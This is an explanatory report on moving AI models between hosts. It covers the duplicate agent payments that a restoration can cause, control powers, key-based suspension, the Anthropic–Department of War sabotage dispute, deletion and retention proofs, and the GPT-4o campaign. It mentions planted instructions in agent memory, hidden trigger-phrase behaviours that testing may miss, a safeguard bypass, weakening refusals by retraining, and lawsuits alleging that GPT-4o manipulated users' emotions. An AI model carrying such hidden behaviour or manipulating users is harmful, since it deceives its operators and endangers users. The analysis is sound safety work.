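Suppose an agent with approval to pay a supplier $10,000 is transferred to a new host. The staff forget to revoke the old copy's credentials, and a program that automatically restarts crashed agents brings that copy back.

| Time | Old copy | New copy | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Stops for the snapshot, with the payment pending | Not yet running | $0 |
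| 10:05 | Restarts, with the payment pending | Starts, with the payment pending | $0 |
| 10:06 | Pays, using reference A | Prepares the payment | $10,000 |
| 10:07 | Records the payment as complete | Pays, using reference B | $20,000 |

Payment services often recognise a repeated request by its reference and ignore it. This fails here because each copy of the agent generates its own reference. Zheng and colleagues tested a similar case with a simulated bank, in which an agent crashed after paying and the system restored it to its state before the payment. The agent paid again in all ten trials, but never paid twice in ten trials without a restoration. Their agents ran one after the other rather than at the same time, but the bank receives the same two requests either way.

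If staff had revoked the old credentials, the payment at 10:06 would have failed. As a second precaution, ordinary software can derive the reference from the invoice number and save it before the snapshot. Both copies then send the same reference, and the bank pays once. The transfer needs both precautions. If the old copy had paid at 9:59 and crashed before recording it, that payment would have been legitimate, and revocation would not have stopped the new copy from paying again. Only the shared reference, or checking with the bank, would have prevented the second payment.

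If an agent is interrupted between acting and saving its progress, it can recover incorrectly whichever step comes first. Wu and colleagues interrupted 96 workflows between the two steps, using workflows that involved payments, messages and other lasting actions. When the agent acted first, recovery went wrong in 90 cases, typically because the agent repeated the action. When it saved first, recovery went wrong in 93, because the record included an action that had never happened. The researchers timed every interruption for the worst moment, so the figures don't measure how often these failures occur in normal use.

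Some services do not recognise repeated references, so the two sides can route every action on them through a gateway that records which copy is in charge. Each handover raises a counter, and the gateway rejects requests that carry a lower number. Ding and colleagues use a similar number to keep data from a cancelled migration out of an active conversation. The gateway should be separate from both hosts, because a network fault can prevent the new host from detecting whether the old one is still running.

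Agent software does not yet provide this protection by default. Zheng and colleagues examined 12 widely used systems and found that none ensures a tool call takes effect exactly once. They propose a log of irreversible actions and a second language model that compares each new request with the log, then returns the earlier result or blocks the request. They have not built it, and they acknowledge that the second model could make mistakes or be manipulated by an attacker. For payments, a fixed reference is simpler and more dependable.

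### Agent memory and personal data

The new host should receive the original text of past conversations if the old system kept it. Some memory systems keep only a list of facts extracted by a model, and nobody can reconstruct the original wording or the reasons from the list. Search indexes matter less, because a new host that uses a different indexing model can build a new index from the text.

Sending stored caches for long-term memory is impractical. Kfir and Kfir estimate that a person who exchanges 30,000 tokens a day with an assistant produces about 49 MB of text in a year, but between 0.34 and 3.6 TB of cache. At 10 Gbit/s, sending the text for a million such users would take about 11 hours, while sending even the smallest caches would take more than eight years.

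All of this can contain personal data. Forough and colleagues count the KV cache as confidential memory, together with conversation history and search indexes. The cache is stored as numbers, but anyone who loads it into the right model can ask what the user said earlier, so it needs the same encryption and access rules as the conversation text.

An agreement to transfer the weights does not by itself permit the transfer of users' data. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation requires a legal basis for passing personal data to another organisation, and sets further conditions if the data leaves the European Economic Area. The cautious choice is to tell users who will hold their memory data, then move it only for those who will continue with the new host.

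A snapshot can also bring back data that a user has since deleted. The old host should keep a list of deletion requests made after the snapshot, and the new host should apply them before it opens the service. The deletions have to cover any summaries, indexes and caches made from the deleted data.

Users sometimes paste passwords into a conversation, and revoking the agent's own credentials does not disable them. Before the transfer, staff can search the agent's memory for these passwords, remove them and advise the users to change them. Staff should also search for instructions that an attacker has planted. If the agent once saved a note from a malicious web page, the note moves with the rest of its memory and may influence the agent on the new host.

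## Who controls the model after the transfer

A developer that serves its own model has at least nine powers over it: the developer can read the weights, run them, decide who may query the model, retrain it, see the logs, change the safeguards, install updates, suspend the service and delete the files. A transfer splits these powers between the developer and the new host. The table shows the usual division under four arrangements, though a contract or special hardware can change individual entries.

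| Power | Developer hosts | Cloud partner hosts | Air-gapped customer hosts | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the weights | Developer | Developer, and the cloud company unless hardware prevents it | Customer, unless hardware prevents it | Anyone |
| Run them | Developer | Cloud company | Customer | Anyone with suitable machines |
| Decide who may query | Developer | Cloud company, on terms agreed with the developer | Customer | Each host |
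| Retrain | Developer | Developer | Customer, if it can read the weights | Anyone with suitable machines |
| See the logs | Developer | Cloud company, and the developer if the contract allows | Customer | Each host |
| Change the safeguards | Developer | Whichever company runs them | Customer, for everything outside the weights | Each host |
| Update | Developer | Developer supplies, cloud company installs | Developer supplies, customer decides whether to install | Developer publishes, each host decides |
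| Suspend | Developer | Cloud company, or the developer through the contract or the key | Customer | Each host, for its own copy |
| Delete | Developer | Cloud company | Customer | Each host, for its own copy |

A host may still be able to do things its contract forbids. For example, a customer that can read the model's weights can retrain it and weaken its refusals. Updating an air-gapped model requires both parties, because the developer has to make the new version and the customer has to install it.

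### Suspending a model through its key

Key release lets a developer keep the power to stop a model after transferring it. If the loading program has to renew its permission every 24 hours, the developer can stop the model within a day by refusing the next renewal or removing the program's measurement from the approved list. A shorter interval stops the model sooner, but then even a brief failure of the key service interrupts a legitimate host. Revocation doesn't affect extracted or published weights, which run without a key.

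On an air-gapped network, whoever runs the key service controls the model. If the customer's staff run it, the developer cannot stop the model. If the developer instead issues permissions that expire after 90 days and sends each new one by courier, it can stop the model by withholding the next one, though this may take up to 90 days. An army may refuse these terms, while a regulator worried about misuse may insist on them. The developer can't satisfy both, because any mechanism for stopping a dishonest customer could also be used against an honest one.

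### Safeguards that stay behind

The refusals trained into the model transfer with its weights, but a host with no connection to the developer has to replace the other protections, which the developer's staff and computers provided.

The host first has to decide who may use the model, confirm their identities and close accounts when people leave. A government laboratory can build on its existing staff checks, but a company that sells access to strangers may have to create a system for checking users.

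Misuse monitoring is harder to replace. Classifiers can flag suspicious requests, but someone has to read the flags and decide what to do. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), a filing in the lawsuit described below, the company cannot operate or access the classifiers and monitoring systems around a Claude model on the US military's networks. It also cannot enforce its usage policy there or directly see how people use the model, so it depends on the customer's promise to follow any ban on a particular use. A single host also sees only its own users' requests, whereas the developer can compare suspicious requests from all its customers. Someone who spreads a harmful project across several hosts may therefore look harmless to each of them.

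When something goes wrong, someone at the host needs the authority to switch the model off at any hour, preserve the logs and investigate. The host needs to tell the developer about any flaw in the model, because other copies of the model have the same flaw. Secrecy rules may prevent a host that does classified work from describing what happened, so the host and developer should agree in advance on what the host can report.

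After the transfer, fixes also no longer arrive automatically. Anthropic told the court that a deployed model is "static", meaning it does not change on its own. This keeps the model's behavior consistent for users, but a trick that gets around its refusals also keeps working until someone installs a new version. If a host takes three months to test each update, attackers have three extra months to use a trick that no longer works on the developer's own service.

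Hosts can also lose safeguards that they did receive. A software update may restore the default settings, staff may switch off a classifier that blocks too many harmless requests, and further training for a special task may weaken the model's refusals. The repeated misuse tests described earlier should reveal most of these losses.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

A dispute over these powers reached the American courts in 2026. The US Department of Defense (which now calls itself the Department of War) began using Claude in 2024, according to the 8 April *Order* (2026) of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In 2025 Anthropic and the Department made a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

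Anthropic attaches a usage policy to every model it supplies. The Department's version prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans, among other uses. By Anthropic's account, the Department accepted this until September 2025, when it demanded permission for "all lawful uses" during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a military platform. Anthropic was willing to change its other restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. It argued that an error by Claude in an autonomous weapon could kill soldiers or civilians, and that surveillance law does not account for what AI can do with vast amounts of information about people.

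A military operation added to the distrust. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), a report on a conservative news site, Anthropic raised concerns about Claude's use in an operation overseas. Media reports in the court record, filed by Anthropic, identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Defence officials then questioned whether they could depend on Claude during operations.

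On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Department's terms. He threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk or commandeer Claude under the Defense Production Act if it refused. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth made the designation under Section 4713, a procurement law against tampering with the government's technology. The Department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, barred other contractors from using Claude in their work for the Department, and ordered its own offices to remove Claude within 180 days (the next section covers the cost of replacing it).

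### Could Anthropic stop or alter Claude?

Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department, set out the government's theory in a memorandum that Anthropic's brief quotes. He argued that the usage restrictions gave Anthropic an "operational veto", and that the company could disable Claude or secretly alter it before or during combat. In a later declaration, he listed ways Anthropic could affect its models before and after delivery.

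The government's case is strongest when it doesn't depend on there being a hidden switch. The D.C. Circuit noted in April that the Department relied on Anthropic for regular updates to Claude, a model with built-in safeguards against uses that Anthropic considers harmful. A military that has planned around the model can't easily do without the next version, and it can't read the weights to see what the developer changed. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, Thayer (2026) makes the related argument that a supplier of critical software creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. A commander would reasonably want to know in advance which tasks the software will refuse.

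Anthropic answered that once Claude is running inside a secure government network, the company has no access to it, no back door or remote kill switch, and no way for staff to log in to change or disable it. If the Department lets in Anthropic engineers with clearances, it supervises their work. The government also tests each model in several stages before deploying it. LLMBase's *Anthropic Claude Sabotage Claims Disputed in Court Filing* (2026) summarises a statement by Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, that updates need the approval of both the government and the cloud provider. In its brief, Anthropic makes the narrower claim that it cannot push changes the Department has not approved.

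Anthropic also disputed that it was a likely saboteur, arguing that a real one would have accepted the contract and kept quiet. Hegseth had ordered the company to keep serving the military for up to six months, and Michael wrote on 4 March, the day after the designation, that the two sides were "very close". Axios' *Anthropic* adds that the administration was meanwhile moving to deploy the company's new Mythos model across the federal government.

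The technical statements come from Anthropic's side, but they are consistent with a closed network, where a developer with no connection to the machine has no obvious way to switch it off. The reassurance about testing is weaker. If Claude refuses to help with an autonomous weapon, testers will discover this quickly because it will refuse openly and often. They are much less likely to find a behaviour that appears only after a secret phrase (see the section on checking the model).

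Nobody has produced evidence that Anthropic planted such a behaviour. According to the brief, Michael's memorandum identifies no actual attempt to disrupt military operations. Anthropic also points out that nobody can fully inspect any company's large language model, and that the wording the Department wanted would not reduce this risk. A developer willing to sabotage its customer could still do so after signing a contract for all lawful uses.

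### The rulings

On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. It considered a financial risk to one company less serious than a court interfering in how the military obtains AI during a conflict. It also told both sides to explain whether and how Anthropic can affect its models before or after delivering them or their updates. In its answer, Anthropic accepted that it can influence how its models work for the Department, but only before they go into operation.

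At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer said that the Department could decline to buy a model that did not meet its needs (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). Anthropic's brief had suggested other remedies short of a ban, including acceptance criteria and operational controls for particular uses.

Anthropic won a parallel case first, on 27 August, when a federal court in California set aside a second designation, which Hegseth had made under a different law. That law requires sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and the judge, Rita Lin, found that enforcing contract terms in good faith did not qualify, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record "slim". Lin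 also ruled that the administration had unconstitutionally punished the company for protected speech, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation, and the majority held that training restrictions into Claude counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to withhold functions the Department considered necessary and authorised, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He added that he had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions".

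Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. The quotation comes from Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, which appears to reprint an ABC News report.

According to these reports, the majority relied on what Anthropic does during training, which the company had never hidden, so the ruling does not depend on Anthropic having a kill switch. Both sides may therefore be right about the technology, because Anthropic can lack any control over the copy on the Department's network and still decide much of what the next version will do.

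A customer can prevent control after delivery by cutting the connections and running its own key service. It can guard against influence before delivery by testing each version and rejecting any update it dislikes, but it then has to live with the old version's flaws. It cannot remove a refusal from the weights unless it can retrain them. An army that needs a model without certain refusals has to settle this with the developer before delivery or choose another model.

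On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers practically every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had overturned rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018.

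### Why nobody can prove deletion

A developer that cannot control a delivered copy may at least want the host to delete it when the contract ends. The host can promise this, but can't prove deletion the way it could prove possession.

A host can prove that it has a file by answering a question that only someone with the file can answer. For example, the developer sends a fresh random number, and the host returns the hash of that number and the file together. No answer can prove that the host has deleted the file, because a host that secretly kept a copy can ignore it and answer any question as an honest host would.

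Inspectors can do better with one particular drive, if they know its capacity and disconnect it from everything else. They fill the whole drive with random data and then ask for randomly chosen pieces back. Suppose someone has modified a 2 TB drive so that it secretly keeps the 1.05 TB example model. The drive has room for only 0.95 TB of the random data, or 47.5 per cent. The chance that it can return ten random pieces is

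0.475¹⁰ ≈ 0.0006, or 0.06 per cent

A drive that passes is almost certainly clean, but a second drive may be in somebody's cupboard.

Audits reduce this remaining doubt. Auditors can compare the host's inventory of copies with its access logs and backup schedules, search its disks for very large files and question staff separately. Searching only for the model's hash is easy to defeat, because changing one bit of the file changes the hash but leaves the model almost as it was. The audit should also cover any versions the host has retrained. A thorough audit makes a hidden copy risky to keep, since several people may have to tell the same lie, but it cannot rule one out.

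If every stored copy is encrypted, destroying the key makes them all useless at once, including forgotten backups. In the 3-of-5 split described earlier, only three holders need to destroy their shares. But anyone who has had the complete key may have kept it, and a 32-byte key, which fits on a slip of paper, is much easier to hide than a terabyte of data. The method is most convincing when the complete key has only ever existed inside protected hardware.

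The developer can do nothing comparable after a public release. It can take its own download page offline and perhaps persuade large hosts to do the same, but it does not know who already has the files.

### Escrow with a neutral custodian

In escrow, a third party keeps a copy and hands it over only if certain events occur. Software customers have long used escrow to obtain source code if a supplier goes out of business. For a model, it could work like this:

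1. The developer and the customer agree on the events that trigger a release, such as bankruptcy, a court order or 90 days without a fix for a serious flaw.
2. The developer deposits the encrypted weights, the other files and the signed manifest.
3. A tester starts the model from the deposit on a protected machine and confirms that it works.
4. The parties split the key, so that the custodian cannot open the deposit alone.
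5. The developer repeats the deposit and the test with each new version.
6. If a trigger occurs, an arbitrator named in the contract confirms it, and the holders release enough shares of the key to the customer.

An escrow custodian's machines need the same security level as the hosts' machines. Escrow also doesn't provide engineers. Holding the weights in escrow would have done little for the Department of War, which already had a running copy. To produce its own updates, the department would have needed permission to retrain the model, and probably also training data and specialists.

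Escrow can also settle an argument about hidden behaviour, because it provides a neutral copy and neither side has to trust the other's files. Suppose that a host discovers, six months after delivery, that a certain phrase makes the model leak documents, and each side blames the other. The tester first checks the host's weights against the signed manifest, then tries the phrase on the escrow copy with the developer's original template and software. If the escrow copy also leaks documents, the behaviour was there before the transfer, and the developer has to explain it. If only the host's system leaks them, a later change caused it, such as retraining or a different chat template.

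### Proof of retention

Sometimes people want assurance that a developer has kept a model rather than deleted it. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its released models for at least as long as the company exists, but outsiders can't check whether it is keeping that promise. An August 2026 proposal would let them check using an existing cryptographic technique called proof of retrievability. The aim is to make such promises credible to the public and to future AI models.

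1. The developer archives the model's files when it retires the model, and registers a fingerprint of them in public.
2. At regular intervals, it computes a short proof from the archived files and publishes it.
3. Anyone can compare the proof with the registered fingerprint. The proof discloses nothing about the contents, and the files never leave the archive.
4. Over the years, the published proofs build up a record that makes a silent deletion visible.

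The proposal puts the storage cost at about $10,000 over thirty years, including spare copies, or about 0.013 per cent of the $78 million that training GPT-4 reportedly cost. Unlike escrow, the proposal also creates no new copy that could be stolen.

In a simple proof of this kind, the developer encrypts the archive and divides it into blocks of 4 kilobytes, about 256 million of them for the example model. It hashes each block, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the fingerprint, remains. For each proof, a public source of random numbers selects some of the blocks, and the developer publishes them with the few hashes that connect each block to the fingerprint. The selection has to be random and made just before the proof, because a developer that knew which blocks would be selected could keep those and delete the rest.

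If a share *f* of the blocks is missing, the chance that a check of *k* random blocks finds a gap is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 1 per cent of the blocks are missing, checking 460 blocks gives a 99 per cent chance of detecting the loss. The whole proof takes up about 2.3 megabytes. A smaller loss could go undetected, so the developer should store enough redundant data to reconstruct a few missing blocks.

The proposal describes a serious gap in its own scheme. A developer could register a file full of zeros, keep it unchanged for thirty years and pass every check, because the proof shows only that the file still matches its fingerprint. An independent auditor therefore has to confirm at the start that the file is a real model. An attestable audit, as described earlier, would suit this purpose.

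The auditor also has to confirm that the archived model is the right one, since a developer could archive a cheaper model under the same name. The proposal suggests registering the model's fingerprint when it first goes into service, or later comparing the archived model's answers with recorded ones. The token-by-token comparison would work well here if the developer had kept the random seeds.

Even if the fingerprint is genuine, the checks cover only the files that the developer registered. An archive without the tokenizer, the inference code or the decryption key could pass the checks for decades and still be useless. The developer should register everything needed to run the model and let the auditor start it from the archive every few years, while machines that can run it still exist.

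## Arguments that a developer cannot transfer a model, and how to test them

A developer that says it "cannot" transfer a model may mean that the model will not run elsewhere, that no recipient can secure it, that it would be unsafe without the developer's safeguards, that law or contract forbids the transfer, that the transfer would expose trade secrets, or that it costs too much. Each claim needs different evidence, and proving one does not prove the others. The strength of a claim also depends on the recipient. Several are much stronger against public release than against transfer to one vetted host, because nobody can choose who holds the weights after a public release.

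### The model will not run elsewhere

A developer's claim that it cannot transfer a model is most credible when it built the model around its own chips. If the compiler, the numerical routines and the software that divides the work among machines exist only inside the company, another host cannot run the model from the weights alone. The developer could support the claim with a list of the parts that the recipient lacks and can't buy or rewrite, and with records of a serious attempt to run the model on other hardware.

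If one copy of a model runs on another host's machines and passes an acceptance test, the claim that the developer cannot transfer it is false. A poor first result doesn't confirm the claim. At first, Kimi K2 produced about a sixth as many valid tool calls on vLLM as on Moonshot's own service, but engineers then fixed most of the difference. Anthropic could hardly make this claim, because it already serves Claude on three companies' chips. A developer whose model has only ever run on one kind of chip has a better case, but any large enough computer can in principle do the same arithmetic, so the obstacle is usually the cost of rewriting the software.

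### No recipient can secure it

A developer that claims no other host could keep the weights secure has to state which security level they need and show that every plausible host falls short of it. Arguing that the weights need SL5, which RAND considered impossible to reach in 2024, counts against keeping the model as much as against moving it, because the developer can't protect the weights to that level either. The claim is more defensible if the developer has reached SL4 and the candidate hosts only SL2, because thieves would then go after the new copy.

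The claim that no suitable recipient exists is false if even one host passes the same inspection as the developer's own data centres. The developer may still judge that the benefit is too small to justify the added risk of a second copy, but that would not make the transfer impossible.

When the claim is used as an argument against public release, it is trivially true, because nobody guards published weights. The dispute is then about whether the weights need guarding, which depends on what the model can do.

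### It would be unsafe without the developer's safeguards

Two models that Anthropic released in June 2026 show how much can depend on safeguards outside the weights. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. It offered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic trained some of Fable 5's protections into the model, but separate classifiers also check requests and send blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards.

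A host that received only Fable 5's weights would probably hold something closer to Mythos 5.

The developer can support the claim by testing the model for misuse with its safeguards off and comparing the results with those of models that anyone can already download. This kind of comparison settled much of a dispute about Fable 5. Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic then found that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic now proposes to rate such bypasses partly by "capability gain", meaning how much more they let a user do than existing tools allow. This measure would also suit an assessment of the risk of transferring a model.

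The claim fails for any kind of harm where the unprotected model adds nothing to what is already public. It also fails if the recipient can run equivalent classifiers and passes the misuse tests with them switched on.

Classifiers cannot safeguard a publicly released model, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the classifiers. In *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun*, Dellinger (2026) reports that after Moonshot's open release of Kimi K3 in July, Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, called the open approach a risk that makes AI "ungovernable", though he added that he might accept the risk from a model at K3's level. His objection applies to weights that anyone can download, so it is not a reason to refuse a transfer to a single vetted host.

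### Law or contract forbids it

An absolute legal prohibition can last less than three weeks. On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

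Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases.

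Anthropic's account is about access and does not mention moving the weights. But a foreign host with a working copy would have given foreign nationals access, so for 18 days Anthropic could presumably have said that the law forbade such a transfer. Even an American host might have had to keep its foreign staff away from the model. The directive did not affect Anthropic's other models, and after 30 June it was no longer an obstacle to transferring these two. A developer that says the law forbids a transfer therefore has to specify the model, the recipient and the date.

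To support a claim that a law, order or contract forbids the transfer, the developer should name the law, order or clause and, if possible, show the text. The claim fails if an independent lawyer finds that the rule does not cover this recipient, if the regulator grants a licence, or if the other party to the contract waives the clause. Waivers matter because developers write some of these restrictions themselves. For example, a developer that has promised one cloud company exclusive hosting can't transfer the model elsewhere under that agreement, but the two companies could agree to change it.

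### It would expose trade secrets

A recipient that can read the weights may be able to infer the architecture, study how the model works internally and build an imitation with less effort. Public release would give every competitor this opportunity. The developer couldn't undo the damage, because the law does not protect information as a secret once it is public.

To support the claim that a transfer would expose a trade secret, the developer could show an outside expert, in confidence, a specific technique that people can recover from the weights, that competitors don't know and that still gives the company an advantage. The claim fails if competitors have published the same technique. A transfer to one host can also avoid exposing the secret if the host signs a confidentiality agreement or runs the model on protected hardware that never reveals the weights.

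A developer can also design a model for publication from the start. OpenAI published open-weight models in August 2025 while keeping its most valuable intellectual property "under wraps" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*). This does not show that OpenAI could publish an older product and reveal as little, because that product may contain techniques that the company left out of the open models.

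### It costs too much

Copying the weights takes minutes, so a serious claim about the cost of a transfer has to concern the other work involved. The American military's 2026 order to remove Claude gives some idea of what that work can include, but the costs apply only partly to a transfer because the military was changing models, not moving one between hosts.

Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a source close to Palantir, the defence software company that hosted Claude on classified networks, who said it was "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones". The related work is slower. Staff have to disconnect Claude from each piece of software separately, and its replacement has to pass strict security reviews. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office there "takes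 months and months and months". Users also have to learn the new model's weaknesses, and Kahn feared that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

Air Force Times reported in March 2026 that recertifying the affected systems could take months, according to one contractor. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certification takes 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. That is two to three times the six months the Pentagon had allowed for the phase-out. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven, its software for intelligence analysis and targeting, because people had built prompts and workflows for it with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Some staff had gone back to searching data in Excel.

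These estimates date from the start of the phase-out, and several came from anonymous people who disliked the order. They do not measure what the change finally cost, but they consistently indicate that installation is the easy part.

Moving the same model to a new host would avoid some of this work. If the copy passes its acceptance test, the old prompts and workflows should still work, and users already know the model's typical mistakes. The new machines would still need security approval. This could take longer than all the other steps combined on a classified network, but may be minor for an ordinary company.

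A developer who argues that a transfer would cost too much can support the claim with an itemised estimate that separates one-off costs from running costs and states who would pay each. A comparable transfer that cost much less would refute the claim, and so would a recipient willing to pay the full cost. Even if the recipient paid, the few engineers who know the model well would have to leave other work to help.

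### "We choose not to"

A developer may face none of these obstacles and still refuse to transfer the model. It may want to protect its sales, deny competitors an advantage or avoid a customer whose plans it dislikes. The refusal may be reasonable, but people should then discuss whether it is a good decision, which technical evidence will not settle.

Asking the developer what would have to change before it could transfer the model is a way to tell an obstacle from a choice. If it answers "a host at SL4" or "an export licence", others can check whether that condition has been met. If it would still refuse once every condition had been met, it is choosing not to transfer the model.

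OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has discussed releasing weights as a question of strategy. In an October 2022 email, he told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 before a competitor did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to find funding. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the email, which became public in a lawsuit.

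In early 2025, a Reddit user asked Sam Altman about releasing weights. Willison records his answer that OpenAI was discussing the idea, that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history", that some colleagues disagreed, and that it was not the top priority. Altman did not say in either case that OpenAI was unable to release a model. But he was speaking generally, and a company that treats release as a strategic choice may still face an obstacle with a particular model.

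### What the precedents prove

One successful transfer refutes the claim that nobody can transfer a model, but it is much weaker evidence about transferring a different model or transferring to a different recipient.

| Precedent | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Claude on the platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft | A developer can offer a closed model through other companies without publishing it | Which of these companies hold a copy of the weights, and whether a smaller host could protect one |
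| Claude on classified military networks, and o3 at Los Alamos | A closed model can run for an outside customer on a closed network | Whether a host without government security and cleared staff could do the same |
| xAI's release of Grok-1 and Grok-2.5 | A company can publish the weights of very large models | Whether publishing another model would be safe, lawful or commercially sensible |

The cloud precedent is slightly weaker than it looks, because a customer can use a model through a cloud company's website while the weights stay on machines the developer controls. Anthropic sets security requirements for partners that run its models, which suggests that some partners hold working copies, but its list of sales platforms does not show which ones.

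The classified networks are better evidence, because an isolated network has to contain its own copy of the model. They show that Anthropic and OpenAI can each deliver a closed model to a host with exceptional security. A university with an ordinary data centre can conclude that the software is portable, but not that its own security meets the developer's requirements.

According to *Open Source GPT-4o Petition* (Damore, 2026), an update by a campaigner, xAI published all 314 billion parameters of Grok-1 in March 2024 under Apache 2.0, a licence with very few restrictions, and released Grok-2.5 in August 2025 under a more restrictive "community" licence. At two bytes per parameter, Grok-1 takes up 628 GB and fits on one machine with eight H200 accelerators, so its release is good evidence that size alone does not prevent publication. However, xAI's willingness to accept the risks of publishing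 its own models doesn't show that those risks were small, or that another company's model would carry the same ones.

### The GPT-4o campaign

OpenAI removed GPT-4o, which many users had grown attached to, from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that newer models now offered much of what people liked about GPT-4o, that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day, and that the company wanted to concentrate on the models most people use. The announcement did not mention the weights. When Fortune (2026) asked about the protests, a spokesperson referred the magazine to the announcement.

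The protesters have asked for several different things:

- *Save GPT-4o*, a petition from early February, requested the weights and architecture under a non-commercial research licence.
- Damore's petition asked for public release. She cited Grok and wrote that "No technical barrier has been publicly explained."
- The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) demanded renewed access in ChatGPT and the public release of "text-only weights" for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.
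- The #Keep4o Community (2026) asked in May for a paid "legacy tier" in ChatGPT, which would require no transfer.
- In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked for the version of March 2025 under Apache 2.0, or at least a public promise not to delete it.
- In October, a supporter known as BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI publish the weights of retired models as an archive, without the training data or methods.

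The last two come from ITHome's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续*, a Chinese article from October 2026 on the state of the campaign. It reports that OpenAI had not responded, and that a petition to keep GPT-4o available in ChatGPT had 23,930 signatures, while *Save GPT-4o* had 472. Many more people have therefore asked to keep using the model than to receive its weights.

These requests concern more than one set of files. After the retirement, OpenAI still offered a version of GPT-4o through its API, the service that lets other companies' software use its models. According to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*, many users preferred a different version, GPT-4o-latest. A host could therefore receive genuine GPT-4o weights that were not the version those users wanted.

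The petitioners are probably right that GPT-4o would run elsewhere. Damore puts its size at 300 to 500 billion parameters. OpenAI has not confirmed this, but even at twice the upper figure, GPT-4o would be slightly smaller than the example model from the earlier sections, which fits on a single machine. OpenAI has also delivered o3 to Los Alamos, and Scientific American reports that the company agreed to put its models on the military's classified networks.

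Altman came closest to addressing the subject in an October 2025 livestream (OpenAI, 2025), when somebody asked whether OpenAI would ever open-source old models such as the original GPT-4. He said it might release them "as museum artifacts someday", but that GPT-4 was big and "not that good". His objection was that few people would find GPT-4 useful, and he was not talking about GPT-4o.

OpenAI's best argument would be that a new host would have to build its own safeguards. In the same livestream, Altman said that people in a fragile psychiatric state could get worse while using a model like GPT-4o, and that it had harmed some users. OpenAI had therefore been sending some sensitive conversations to a different model, and a new host would need its own software to do this. According to ITHome, families began suing OpenAI in August 2025, and seven more lawsuits in November alleged that GPT-4o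 manipulated users' emotions in long conversations.

The July coalition replied that OpenAI's safety report of August 2024 had rated GPT-4o low risk for cyberattacks, biological threats and autonomous behaviour. But none of those categories covers emotional dependence, and the report is seven months older than the version the coalition wants.

The #keep4o movement also cites a survey of 604 users, in which 75 per cent said the model had improved their relationships with other people and 1 per cent reported worse social outcomes. Supporters organised the survey, and people harmed by the model were probably less likely to take part, so the results can't show that an unrestricted release would be safe.

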